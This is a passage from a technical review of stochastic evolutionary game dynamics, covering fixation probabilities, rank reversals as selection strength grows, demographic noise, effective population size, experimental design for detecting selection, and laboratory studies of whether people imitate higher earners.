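The method is attractive because it needs only pairwise fixation probabilities. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, applied it with the Fermi rule to players who may sign an agreement before a Prisoner's Dilemma. A strategy specifies whether to sign, what to do if both players sign, and what to do otherwise, which gives eight strategies and 56 fixation probabilities. Two strategies that refuse to sign and differ only in how they would behave under an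 agreement always act alike. A single mutant of either fixes in a population of the other with probability 1/N, so the population moves between them by drift alone.

### Rankings that reverse as selection strengthens

In the three-strategy example under the Fermi rule, all-1 is slightly more common than all-2 at β = 0.1. The order reverses near β = 1, and at β = 3 all-2 is about three times as common as all-1.

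*Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008) shows that, under weak selection, a strategy is more common than average if, on average, it is more likely to take over the others than they are to take it over. In a three-strategy example, strategy 1 loses to both rivals by modest margins. Strategy 2 beats strategy 1 but loses heavily to strategy 3, so strategy 1 has a better average than strategy 2. Under strong selection, the outcome depends on how long the population stays in each state, and a population made up entirely of strategy 2 is harder to leave than one made up entirely of strategy 1.

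Changing the strength of selection can reorder only the less common strategies, or it can change which strategy is most common. Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, studied a group project with cooperators who contribute, defectors who do not, and punishers who contribute and also pay to fine defectors. Punishers were the most common under weak selection, but defectors were the most common at moderate selection strength. This happened whether fitness was a linear or an exponential function of payoff.

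They also drew the payoffs of three-strategy games at random and applied the Fermi rule. About a quarter of the games had at least one change of rank as β increased, and the proportion rose quickly with the number of strategies. Checking only the extremes of β can miss such changes. For any smooth, increasing copying rule, any β and a large enough population, they constructed a game in which all three strategies are equally common at zero and at infinite selection strength, yet two of them swap ranks at that β. Real payoffs are not random draws, so the one-in-four figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that such games are not rare.

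With two strategies and two-player games, the ranking never changes under a pairwise-comparison rule. With three players per game, the ranking stays fixed under the Fermi rule but can change under a copying curve with nearly the same shape as the Fermi curve.

### Three strategies at once

The chain does not cover populations that start with three strategies. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, analysed one using the linear pairwise rule. In their Hawk–Dove game, the cost of a fight is twice the value of the resource. Some individuals always play Hawk, some always play Dove, and mixed players play each with probability one half.

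Whenever Hawks and Doves are equally common, all three types earn the same, however many mixed players there are. The replicator equation therefore has a line of equilibria, and random sampling moves the population along it until the mixed players take over or vanish. Nunn and colleagues' formula gives mixed players a 51% chance of taking over if they start as a third of the population, alongside equal numbers of Hawks and Doves, compared with 33% under unbiased drift. The 51% is the same for any large population, whereas researchers had argued earlier that mixed players should almost always win in a large population. Simulations with 2,000 individuals agreed with the formula.

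The bias comes from sampling noise, which pushes the population off the line. Payoffs then pull it back along curved paths that end, on average, at a point with slightly more mixed players.

### Populations that change size

Czuppon and Traulsen found that when population size varies but the two types are identical, the probability that one takes over still equals its initial share, whatever the initial population size. The result changes when the types affect population size differently.

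Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, modelled microbes that release a substance that helps all nearby cells grow. Producing it lowers a cell's birth rate by a fraction ε. Non-producers benefit from the substance without this reduction, so without random fluctuations they always take over. But a population of only producers averages N_x individuals, which is more than the average of N_y in a population of only non-producers.

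If production costs nothing, a lone producer takes over a population of non-producers with probability 1/N_y, and a lone non-producer takes over a population of producers with probability 1/N_x. If the populations have 200 producers or 100 non-producers, these chances are 1% and 0.5%. The larger population is harder to invade, so producers remain the better invaders even at a small cost. Written in terms of the two sizes, the condition that Constable and colleagues derive is

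ε < ln(N_x/N_y)/N_y

For 200 and 100 individuals, the cost of the public good must be below 0.7%, and for 2,000 and 1,000 it must be below 0.07%. The effect therefore requires very small populations or a very low cost.

Dividing the population into many patches with little migration between them doubles the permitted cost of production, because a patch of producers holds more individuals and sends out more migrants. The effect then depends on the size of each patch, so the whole population can be very large. The advantage disappears if cells or the substance they produce spread too fast between patches.

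"Reversal" here means that a producer is the better invader, not necessarily that an unstructured population spends most of its time with producers. If mutants arise in proportion to population size, 200 producers generate twice as many non-producing mutants as 100 non-producers generate producing ones. At zero cost, this exactly cancels the difference between the fixation probabilities of 1% for a producer and 0.5% for a non-producer.

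Types can also differ in turnover, which Bhat and Guttal (2025), in *Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics for Finite Populations and the Noise-Induced Reversal of Selection*, define as the birth rate plus the death rate. Growth is the birth rate minus the death rate, so two types with equal growth can have very different turnover. Chance then favours the one with the lower turnover.

Suppose a type makes up 50 of 100 individuals. If it gains ten, its share rises to 60/110, or 54.5%. If it loses ten, its share falls to 40/90, or 44.4%. The average of the two is 49.5%, so random fluctuations lower its share by half a percentage point on average. A type with more births and deaths fluctuates more and loses more. If the total stays at 100, the shares are 60% and 40%, which average 50%, and the loss disappears. The Moran process and the copying rules hold N constant, so they do not produce this effect.

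When one type has both a higher birth rate and a higher death rate than the other, by ε_b and ε_d, its expected share declines despite faster growth if

(N − 1)(ε_b − ε_d) < 2ε_d

A type whose birth rate is higher by 0.11 and whose death rate is higher by 0.10 grows faster by 0.01, but chance outweighs this advantage in populations of up to 20. Among 1,000 individuals, chance would outweigh the growth advantage only if it were below about 0.0002. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Fluctuating Population Sizes and Strong Mutualism* (2014) also finds a selection term of order 1/N that can oppose ordinary selection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In all of these models, fluctuations in population size matter mainly when the ordinary advantage is no larger than about 1/N.

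### Payoffs that fluctuate for everyone

A shock such as a drought or a market crash can change payoffs for the whole population at once. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, let the payoffs vary at random from one generation to the next, by the same amounts for everybody and with no effect on their average. In a large population with weak selection, the share x of A then follows

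dx/dt = βx(1 − x)[π_A − π_B + β(1/2 − x)V]

where V is the variance of the payoff gap between A and B. The new term pushes the population toward an even split. Suppose A has a share of 10% in a Moran process. In a generation that doubles A's relative fitness, A's chance of supplying the next model rises to 18.2%, and in one that halves it, the chance falls to 5.3%. The average is 11.7%, so the rare strategy gains from fluctuations that are balanced on paper.

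In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, cooperators earn 1 less than defectors at every x. If all payoffs rise and fall in proportion, V is also the same at every x, and setting the bracket to zero gives x = 1/2 − 1/(βV). Cooperators and defectors coexist if βV exceeds 2. At β = 0.1, coexistence requires the payoff gap to have a standard deviation above 4.5, several times its average. At that threshold, cooperating would be the better choice in about 41% of generations. With a standard deviation of 6.3, cooperators settle at a quarter of the population.

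So the fluctuations have to be much larger than the payoffs when selection is weak, but only about as large when β is about 1. When the noise is proportional to the payoffs, Wang and colleagues find seven kinds of outcome in two-strategy games instead of the usual four.

### Who meets whom

On a network, individuals interact only with their neighbours, and rules that agree in a well-mixed population can favour opposite strategies. Take the same Prisoner's Dilemma on a large ring where a block of cooperators borders a block of defectors. Summed over both neighbours, the border cooperator earns 1 and the border defector earns 3, while the cooperators behind the border earn 4 and the defectors behind it earn 0. Under pairwise comparison, only the two border players can change anything, and the defector usually wins. Under "death–birth" copying, a random individual gives up its strategy and its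 neighbours compete to replace it in proportion to fitness. If the border defector is chosen, a cooperator with 1 competes against a defector with 0. If the border cooperator is chosen, a cooperator with 4 competes against a defector with 3. Cooperators have the advantage both times because they no longer compete directly with the neighbours they help. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, note that on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, pairwise comparison cannot favour cooperation in this kind of game. Death–birth copying can, depending on the shape of the network. On a star, with one hub linked to everyone else, no benefit is large enough. On a wheel, which is a ring with a hub, a sufficiently large benefit works once there are more than eight members.

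### Which predictions carry over

Predictions about chance alone hold under most changes to the model. Predictions about the effect of payoffs hold under such changes only in a well-mixed population of constant size, and only if selection is weak or one strategy has the higher payoff however many individuals use it.

| Prediction | Holds in | Fails in |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy eventually takes over | every model here without mutation | rules that let individuals adopt absent strategies |
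| A neutral newcomer takes over with probability 1/N | the Moran process, copying rules, populations of varying size, and networks if we average over its starting positions | rules under which nobody copies an equal; types that differ in turnover |
| Weak selection changes 1/N by the same amount, once β is rescaled | smooth rules in well-mixed populations of constant size | networks |
| A strategy that earns less at every count does worse than a neutral one | the same populations, at any β | death–birth copying on some networks |
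| The better invader of two strategies stays the same as β grows | pairwise-comparison rules with two-player games | some Moran processes with linear fitness; some games with more players |
| The better invader is the same under every update rule | weak selection in well-mixed populations | stronger selection, as with strategies 1 and 3 in the Moran process and under the Fermi rule |
| The ranking of three or more strategies stays the same as β grows | about three-quarters of random three-strategy games | the remaining quarter, and more often with more strategies |

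## What an observed takeover can show

Suppose one member of a group of 100 starts using strategy A, and some time later all 100 use it. Under drift alone, a strategy that starts with one user takes over the group 1% of the time. Suppose some weak form of selection raises this to 1.5%. The takeover is then 1.5 times as probable under selection as under drift (a likelihood ratio of 1.5). Someone who had considered the two explanations equally likely should now give selection a probability of 60%.

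Failed introductions are also evidence. A newcomer fails with probability 98.5% under selection and 99% under drift, so each failure multiplies the odds of selection by 0.995, and 80 failures offset the evidence from one takeover. An observer who records takeovers but overlooks failures will therefore infer selection too often.

Stronger selection leaves clearer evidence, but only if failed introductions are also recorded. Suppose each newcomer has a 9.5% chance of taking over under selection and a 1% chance under drift. A takeover on the first attempt then favours selection by 9.5 to 1. If it was the only takeover in 100 introductions, the evidence favours drift by about 775 to 1.

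### How many runs it takes

To plan an experiment we need a measure of A's advantage. Suppose that γ, the odds that the next change is a loss for A rather than a gain, is the same at every count, and define s by γ = exp(−s). Under the Fermi rule, s is β times the payoff gap. In the Moran process it is the logarithm of A's relative fitness, so a 1% advantage gives an s of almost exactly 0.01. The formula for a constant advantage becomes

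φ_k = (1 − exp(−sk)) / (1 − exp(−sN))

In a population of 100, a lone newcomer's chance is 1.5% when s = 0.00885.

Now start with half the population using A, so that k = N/2, and write y for exp(−Ns/2). The numerator is 1 − y and the denominator is 1 − y², which equals (1 − y)(1 + y). The factor 1 − y cancels, leaving

φ_{N/2} = 1 / (1 + exp(−Ns/2))

With s = 0.00885 this is 60.9%, compared with 50% under drift.

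Let p₀ be the chance of a takeover under drift and p₁ the chance under selection. A one-sided test that wrongly reports selection 5% of the time, and detects it 80% of the time when it is present, requires about

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

independent runs. For single newcomers, the bracket is 0.266 and the difference is 0.005, so n is about 2,800. For runs that begun at half and half, the bracket is 1.233 and the difference is 0.109, so n is about 130. In those 130 runs, A should win about 65 times under drift and 79 times under selection, and the test reports selection if A wins at least 75.

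The table compares four starting points for the same advantage. The run lengths are averages for the Moran process under drift.

| A users at the start | Takeovers under drift | Takeovers under selection | Runs required | Generations per run | Generations in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% | 2,800 | 5 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 14.4% | 320 | 32 | 10,000 |
| 25 | 25% | 33.8% | 160 | 56 | 9,000 |
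| 50 | 50% | 60.9% | 130 | 69 | 9,000 |

Starting with the two strategies in equal numbers cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of about 22, but each run lasts 13 times as long, so the total time under observation falls by only about 40%. An even start therefore helps greatly when each run is expensive to set up, as with paid volunteers, but only modestly when the main constraint is observation time.

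From an even start, the required number of runs is roughly 99/(Ns)² while Ns is small, so halving the advantage quadruples the work.

Recording every change on the way adds surprisingly little if the advantage is constant. Under the Fermi rule, where payoffs affect only the direction of changes, a path with U gains and D losses for A has the likelihood ratio

exp(s(U − D)/2) / cosh(s/2)^(U + D)

where cosh(s/2), the average of exp(s/2) and exp(−s/2), is barely above 1. The start and the end of the path determine U − D, which is 99 when a lone newcomer takes over a population of 100. The numerator is then 1.55. A typical neutral takeover involves about 3,300 changes, which makes the denominator about 1.03, and the ratio comes back to 1.5.

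Similarly, in the weak-selection formula of Yu and colleagues, payoffs change the probability of reaching a given share by a factor that does not depend on the time taken. They checked this with 40,000 simulated runs per setting in a population of 1,000, but only over the first six generations. Over a whole takeover, the time taken can give information about selection if A's advantage changes with its frequency.

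### What the outcomes leave open

The half-and-half formula contains N and s only as a product, so the share of runs that A wins cannot separate them. If A wins 61% of runs, Ns is about 0.9, which fits 100 individuals with an advantage of 0.9% as well as 1,000 individuals with an advantage of 0.09%. Changing the starting share does not separate them either, because a population that starts with share x of A has a takeover probability of (1 − exp(−Nsx))/(1 − exp(−Ns)), which for any given x depends only on Ns.

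*Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* simulates enzymes evolving in populations of 100 and of a million. Every mutation starts at a share of one half, so a neutral mutation takes over half the time. This saves computing time but removes the effect of population size on a neutral mutation's chance of taking over.

A lone newcomer's chance of taking over depends on N and s separately. In principle, a record of the changing shares does too, because the size of the fluctuations indicates N and the trend in the shares indicates s, as in the maximum-likelihood method of *Self-contained Beta-with-Spikes approximation for inference under a Wright–Fisher model*.

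The advantage s is β times the payoff gap, and even an observer who sees every act of copying can learn only this product. If people copy someone with a higher payoff 52.5% of the time, the product is 0.1, which could mean a gap of 0.1 and β = 1, or a gap of 10 and β = 0.01. An experimenter who sets the payoffs in euros can divide by the gap and report β per euro, but a historian who does not know how much a better plough was worth to its owner cannot separate β from the gap.

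An observer also cannot identify the update rule from outcomes near neutrality, because the fixation probabilities under the rules that Wu and colleagues compared differ there only by a rescaling of β. Takeovers last longer under the Fermi rule than under the Moran process, but an observer can use this difference to tell the two apart only by knowing how many opportunities to copy occur in a day.

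### The population size that matters

N in these formulas is the number of individuals in an idealized population. In real populations, some individuals are copied far more than others, and the outcome is noisier than the head count suggests. The effective population size, N_e, is the size of an ideal population, usually the bag-of-balls model, that has the same amount of sampling noise. For a population of constant size,

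N_e = (N − 1)/σ²

where σ² is the variance, across individuals, in the number of offspring or copiers that each one has. Even a Moran population of 100 has an effective size of only about 50, because some members happen to live much longer than others and leave more offspring. In terms of N_e and an advantage s per generation, the half-and-half formula is 1/(1 + exp(−N_e s)).

Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, calculated the effective population size, N_e, for several ways of learning. If a new random set of R people serves as models in each generation and everyone else copies only from them, N_e equals R, however large the population is. Suppose that strategy A has an advantage of 1% per generation in a population of 100. If anyone can be a model, A takes over in 73% of runs that start evenly split, and about 27 runs are enough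 to detect the advantage. If only ten people serve as models in each generation, A takes over in 52.5% of runs, and detecting the same advantage takes about 2,500 runs.

Network structure also affects N_e. In simulations with 1,000 people, Deffner and colleagues found that N_e equalled the population size when people were connected at random. It was lower when a few people had most of the connections, and higher when people learned mainly within local clusters. Because people learn different things from different people, each trait can have its own N_e in the same population.

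Past population sizes also affect the effective population size, N_e. Deffner and colleagues calculate that N_e is about 92 for a population of 1,000 that had shrunk to ten individuals ten generations earlier.

In *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, Waples (2024) considers ten parents with a total of 75 offspring. If each parent has five or ten offspring, the effective population size, N_e, is 10.1, but if one has 50, another has 25 and the rest have none, it is 1.8. Selection itself lowers N_e, because it makes some individuals more successful than others. The payoff differences that an experimenter wants to measure can therefore also increase the drift that obscures them.

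Rules of thumb for N_e are rough. *Framework for assessing genetic variation in livestock* cites an average N_e of about a tenth of the head count across many species, but a median of 3% of the head count across more than 500 livestock breeds. N_e is also hard to estimate in the laboratory. *Strength of selection potentiates distinct adaptive responses in an evolution experiment* describes yeast populations that alternate between sexual and asexual generations and change greatly in size, which breaks many of the assumptions behind the standard estimates of N_e. The study uses a method for estimating s that tolerates errors in N_e of several orders of magnitude.

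The head count N still matters. *Protein evolution depends on multiple distinct population size parameters* argues for distinguishing it from N_e, because the head count and the mutation rate together determine how many new variants appear, while N_e determines how effectively selection acts on them. A neutral newcomer's chance of taking over also depends on the head count. If every member is equally likely to be the newcomer, its average chance is 1/N, even if only ten people are ever copied.

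Not knowing N_e is therefore a smaller problem for detecting selection than for measuring it. If the experimenter assigns A to a random half of the population, drift alone gives A a 50% chance of fixation whatever N_e is, so a fixation rate clearly different from 50% is evidence that something favours one strategy. Estimating s from that difference requires N_e, as does concluding from a rate near 50% that s is small.

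### A game that passes for neutral

The calculations so far assume that A's advantage is the same at every count, but in a game it usually changes with the count, and early losses can cancel later gains. Take a coordination game with a = 3, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 2, which has x* = 1/3. In a population of 100, A's payoff advantage with j users is (3j − 101)/99. A lone A earns 0.99 less than the others, and each of 99 A users earns 1.98 more than the last B. The payoffs differ at every count, because the advantage would be zero only at j = 33.67. Yet by the one-third rule a lone A has almost exactly the neutral chance of taking over.

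Altrock and Traulsen give a weak-selection formula for any starting number k, which we can rewrite as

φ_k ≈ k/N + β × k(N − k)/(2N) × (A's payoff advantage at a count of (N + k)/3)

Each starting point thus tests the payoffs at a different frequency: about one third for a lone A, one half for an even split, and about two thirds for a lone B (k = N − 1). The exact sums for β = 0.01 under the Fermi rule show how much this matters. The last column uses the same 5% and 80% standards as before.

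| Start | Outcome counted | Chance under drift | Chance in this game | Runs required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A, 99 B | A takes over | 1% | 0.985% | about 2.6 million |
| 50 A, 50 B | A takes over | 50% | 55.8% | about 460 |
| 99 A, 1 B | B takes over | 1% | 0.60% | about 3,300 |

An experimenter who only introduced single A users would conclude, after any feasible number of trials, that payoffs did not matter. Starting with equal numbers of A and B reveals the effect of payoffs quickly in this game, but it can miss selection in others. If a = d = 2 and b = c = 1, the game is symmetric between the two strategies and x* is one half. A then wins exactly half of the evenly split runs at any β, although a lone newcomer of either type is less likely to take over than a neutral one. The payoff gap is linear in A's share of the population, so estimating its height and slope requires at least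 two starting points.

The duration of successful takeovers is another clue. By Altrock and Traulsen's first-order formula, a successful lone A in the 3–1–1–2 game takes over in about 8% less time than a neutral newcomer. In a coexistence game with payoff gaps of the same size but opposite sign at every count, it needs about 8% more. Durations vary so much that detecting an 8% difference would take about 250 takeovers, or about 25,000 introductions. That is a hundredth of the introductions needed when counting lone A's successes, but far more than the even start needs. A slow takeover does not prove drift, since a favoured strategy can also be slower than a neutral one.

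The path a population takes before fixation is most useful for telling selection from drift when selection pulls the population toward a mixture. One of Yu and colleagues' examples is a Hawk–Dove game with its equilibrium at one third A. Their runs started evenly split, so under drift a population was as likely to be at 40% A later as at 60%. With a selection strength of 0.01 and 1,000 individuals, their formula makes 40% about 90 times as likely as 60%, a difference that can be seen long before either strategy disappears.

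### Selection without payoffs

If A wins far more than half of the evenly split runs, something favours A, but it may not be A's payoff. People may prefer a name because it is easy to pronounce or comes first in a list. Such a copying bias is a form of selection because it makes some strategies systematically more likely to be copied, and it spreads a strategy in the same way as a payoff advantage.

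Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, models this for groups of language models that settle on a name for an object. Each agent holds a probability for each of two labels. At each step one agent sends m labels, drawn at random according to its probabilities, to another agent, which moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way toward what it received. A small bias multiplies the speaker's odds of choosing the first label by exp(h). From an even start, the first label wins with probability of about

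1 / (1 + exp(−mNh/α))

This is the half-and-half formula with 2mh/α in place of s. Agents in the model receive no payoffs, yet its outcomes look just like those of a game with a constant payoff advantage, and they determine only the combination mNh/α. In Tanaka's experiments with the language model GPT-4o, the winning label varied from run to run in groups of eight, while "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800.

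Conformity is a different kind of bias because it favours whichever variant is more common. In Deffner and colleagues' model, people choose a variant with a probability proportional to its frequency raised to a power θ. With θ = 1.5, if 60% of the population uses a variant, people adopt it about 65% of the time. This pushes the population away from an even split in both directions, as a coordination game with x* = 1/2 would, and makes it hard for a new variant to spread. Conformity cannot be detected by starting from an even split, because neither variant has an advantage over the other.

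If people copy the famous, A may spread quickly because a famous person happened to adopt it, even though nobody prefers it to B. Another famous person could as easily have adopted B, so across many runs this is drift in a population with a small N_e. We cannot distinguish it from selection by observing a single fast takeover.

Experimenters can separate the effect of payoffs from that of a fixed preference for one label by swapping the payoffs between labels. Suppose that A wins 73% of runs that start evenly split when A pays more, and 62% when the same extra payment goes to B. The half-and-half formula turns these results into values of Ns/2 of 1.0 and 0.5. If the two effects add, the average of these values, 0.75, is the effect of the label, and half their difference, 0.25, is the effect of the payoff, so the label matters three times as much. Without the swap, the 73% would have looked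 like clear evidence that people copy success.

### What a neutral baseline is for

A neutral model is worth testing even though people rarely choose a tool, a word or a source at random. The baseline of k/N holds whenever A is as likely to gain a user as to lose one at every count. For example, one student may cite the preprint because it is free, and another the textbook because a supervisor wrote it. As long as such reasons do not favour one source on balance, the group behaves like one that copies at random.

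A researcher doesn't have to believe the model to use it for estimating how often a takeover would happen if the proposed cause were absent. Tanaka concludes that agreement within a group of language models is not by itself evidence of collective reasoning, because sampling noise alone can produce it. The paper compares its model to the ideal gas law, which describes no real gas exactly but is a standard for measuring how far real gases depart from it.

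The objection has some force against careless use of the test. If no two strategies are ever exactly equal, a large enough experiment will always reject neutrality. In a population of 100, about 9,900 runs that start with equal numbers of each strategy would detect an advantage of 0.1%, which raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 51.2%. Such a result shows that selection exists but has very little effect on which strategy wins.

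Small experiments have the opposite problem. With only 20 runs, each started with equal numbers of A and B, a test at the 5% level would miss the 0.9% advantage from the start of this section about six times in seven. If A won 12 of the 20, a 95% confidence interval for A's chance of winning would run from 36% to 81%. In a population of 100, that interval corresponds to s between about −0.011 and 0.029. This range includes drift, a disadvantage for A, and an advantage more than three times as large as the one that 130 runs can usually detect.

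## Experiments with people

Applying the fixation formulas to a human population requires knowing whether people copy neighbours with higher payoffs at all, and how strong selection is (β). Laboratory experiments can measure both, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and records every choice.

### Four hundred students on a grid

For *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues recruited 400 first-semester biology students in Germany and divided them into groups of 16. A computer placed each group on a 4 × 4 grid with joined edges, so that everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, a student chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. A defector who met a cooperator earned €0.40, and the cooperator earned nothing. After each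 round, the students saw their own total and their neighbours' choices and totals. They received their earnings in cash at the end.

In 15 of the 25 groups, students kept the same neighbours throughout. These groups made 5,760 decisions to keep or change a strategy. The simplest rule to test was strict imitation, in which a student does whatever the highest earner in the neighbourhood has just done. At the start, 62% of choices agreed with this rule. The share that disagreed fell by about 4% of its value each round, from 38% to roughly 16% by the last decision.

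The 62% includes choices that matched the highest earner's by chance, since with only two options a student who tossed a coin would agree with the highest earner half the time. Traulsen and colleagues allow for this in their simulations, but *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites the 62% as the share of choices that imitation accounts for. If 38% of choices disagree with the rule, about as many agree with it by luck, which leaves 24% for real imitation at the start. The same calculation gives about 69% at the end.

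They then fitted the Fermi rule, under which the chance of copying rises smoothly with the payoff gap. They could not observe whom a student was considering copying, so they compared each student's payoff with that of the best-paid neighbour who had made the opposite choice. The chance of switching rose with that neighbour's payoff advantage, and the best fit was β = 1.20 ± 0.25 per euro. Using the average payoff of the neighbours who had chosen differently gave almost the same value, 1.15.

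Cooperators and defectors behaved differently, so the researchers also fitted a separate curve to each, adding a constant for reluctance to switch. The table shows what the curves imply at two payoff gaps. The second gap, €0.48, is how much more a defector would earn than a cooperator per round, on average, if the 16 players met at random.

| | β per euro | Switches when payoffs are equal | Switches when defectors earn €0.48 more | Switches when all four neighbours do the same as the student |
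|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 0.67 ± 0.28 | 53% | 61% | 28% |
| Defectors | 0.99 ± 0.23 | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| Single curve for both | 1.20 ± 0.25 | 50% | 64% of cooperators, 36% of defectors | – |

Cooperators were more likely to switch to defection than defectors were to switch to cooperation, even at equal payoffs. On the separate curves, the odds that a switch goes toward defection are 1.7 to 1 when payoffs are equal and 2.8 to 1 when defectors earn €0.48 more. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the pull toward defection at the €0.48 gap is therefore independent of payoffs. An observer who saw only the outcomes would attribute this part of the selection to defectors' higher payoffs.

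This is strong selection. In a well-mixed group of 16 whose members changed strategy only according to the single curve, a lone defector would take over the group 44% of the time, compared with 6% under neutral drift. A lone cooperator would do so about 8 times in 100,000. Traulsen and colleagues warn that results derived for weak selection may not apply to people.

When all four neighbours had made the same choice as a student, the student had nobody to copy but still switched about a quarter of the time (last column of the table). The figure for defectors is based on 1,400 such situations, and the figure for cooperators on only 45. Traulsen and colleagues treat these switches as the counterpart of mutations, though some were surely deliberate, since a cooperator among cooperators can earn the most by defecting and may expect a neighbour to do it first.

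Most models assume a much lower exploration rate. The method that treats a population as jumping between uniform states works only if new variants appear at a rate far below 1/N² per step, which is 0.4% for 16 people. The students explored at about 60 times that rate. If 16 defectors each switch with probability 25%, the group stays uniform for another round only 1% of the time.

### The same students with changing neighbours

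In the other ten groups, the computer moved everyone to a new place on the grid after each round. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) compared these groups with the 15 fixed ones. Cooperation started at about 70% in both treatments and fell at the same pace, although theory had predicted more cooperation with fixed neighbours, because cooperators can form clusters and help one another. Players' responses to payoff gaps and their rates of spontaneous switching did not differ significantly between treatments.

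The copying rule stayed the same when partners changed every round. This supports putting measured values into the takeover formulas, which assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. But the evidence comes from 25 groups of one size playing one game, and the researchers call for tests with larger groups and other payoffs.

Grujić and colleagues also found that, over the whole experiment, about 75% of choices matched what the best earner nearby had done. But defection almost always earned the most, so anyone who defected for any reason looked like an imitator, and the share of matches was nearly identical to the share of defectors. To estimate how much of the matching came from imitation, they kept every student's choices and shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times, which removes any real copying. The real data matched the best earner only slightly more often than the shuffled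 data, though the difference was statistically significant.

They also simulated populations that followed each of three rules fitted to the data: strict imitation with random exploration, the Fermi rule with exploration, and a rule based on how many neighbours cooperate. Under all three, a fixed grid produced no more cooperation than random mixing, even in much larger populations. The grid helped only when simulated players imitated strictly and never explored, because exploration breaks up the clusters.

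### Do people look at payoffs at all?

The third rule is called "moody conditional cooperation". People who cooperated in the last round are more likely to cooperate again the more of their neighbours did so. People who defected are, if anything, less likely to cooperate when more neighbours do. The rule does not depend on neighbours' payoffs. The pattern first appeared in the lattice experiment that Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) ran for *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*. Most players in that experiment behaved this way, according to *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2012). The others nearly always defected or, more rarely, nearly always cooperated.

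*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, by Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, challenges the copying models most directly. It applied the same tests to three lattice experiments and found no significant evidence for imitating the best neighbour or for pairwise comparison, while all three supported moody conditional cooperation. Its co-authors included Traulsen, Semmann and Milinski, who had run the student experiment. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) reaches the same conclusion from earlier work, in which players could see their neighbours' payoffs and still did not copy those who did better.

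These experiments share a weakness. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, what neighbours do and what they earn are tightly linked, so a response to one is hard to tell from a response to the other. To separate the two, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people play 50 rounds in groups of 16 on the same kind of grid. Players in five groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and players in the other four saw only the choices.

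Overall cooperation looked the same in both treatments, falling from 50% to about 30% within ten rounds, but the treatments differed in who switched. Grujić and Lenaerts modelled the chance of switching as a logistic curve, the same shape as the Fermi rule, in which the coefficient on the payoff gap corresponds to β. This coefficient was 0.064 per point when people could see earnings and 0.026 when they could not. At a gap of ten points, the modelled chance of switching was about 44% with earnings visible and about 35% with earnings hidden.

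So people do respond to payoff gaps when they can see them, which supports the imitation models against the earlier comparison. But the coefficient was also positive for people who did not know what their neighbours earned. A cooperator surrounded by defectors earns nothing while each defector earns something, so anyone who stops cooperating after being exploited will seem to be copying a richer neighbour. Such reactions could account for about two-fifths of the apparent selection strength in the visible treatment, and probably for part of the β of 1.20 from the student experiment.

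The statistical support is also weaker than it looks. Grujić and Lenaerts had only nine groups and counted each decision as a separate data point, although the decisions of 16 people who react to one another for 50 rounds are far from independent. They add that people may react to a large gap more from emotion than from a considered decision to copy success.

The two measurements also give different values of β. A point was worth €0.02, so 0.064 per point is 3.2 per euro, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 for the three curves from the German students. Those students saw their earnings on the screen in units of ten cents, and their values per unit shown are 0.07 to 0.12, much closer to 0.064. This would be expected if people respond to the numbers they see and hardly consider what they are worth. But the two experiments defined the payoff gap differently, so they cannot show whether this is the explanation.

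### Newer measurements

Recent work mostly moves away from payoff comparison. Zheng and colleagues argue that people often see what others do but not what they earn, and that models should have individuals learn by trial and error from their own results. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* offers an alternative explanation of the moody pattern using a model of this type, in which players judge their own past payoffs against an aspiration level. Trial and error, like logit choice, can bring back a strategy that nobody currently uses, so there is no fixation to predict.

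The estimated effect of neighbours on cooperation can be small. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) takes a response rule that experimenters had derived from a cooperation game and splits it into a part that ignores the neighbours and a part that responds to them. By this estimate, people would cooperate about 28% of the time with no influence from others, and the influence adds about 7 percentage points.

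Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, studied copying when nobody's earnings were shown. Their 606 participants, most of them in groups of eight, guessed over 20 rounds whether an urn held more red or more green balls, and each saw a new ball after every guess. In one treatment everyone saw all the balls drawn for the group. In another they also saw everyone's past guesses, which added no information about the urn. People who saw the guesses did better, and they relied on the guesses almost exclusively when the balls were close to evenly split. A model in which people respond noisily to a weighted sum of evidence and others' actions reproduced the main results.

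If the same holds outside the laboratory, people copy most when two options look equally good, which is also when theory expects neutral drift to decide the outcome. However, following the majority is a form of conformity, so the resulting changes in the options' frequencies are not neutral drift.

The rule may also change with experience. *When groups attract* (2026) describes an experiment in which people preferred whichever way of learning had predicted rewards more reliably for them. If so, a β fitted to one session would partly reflect how useful copying had been in that session.

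### Fitting the ultimatum game

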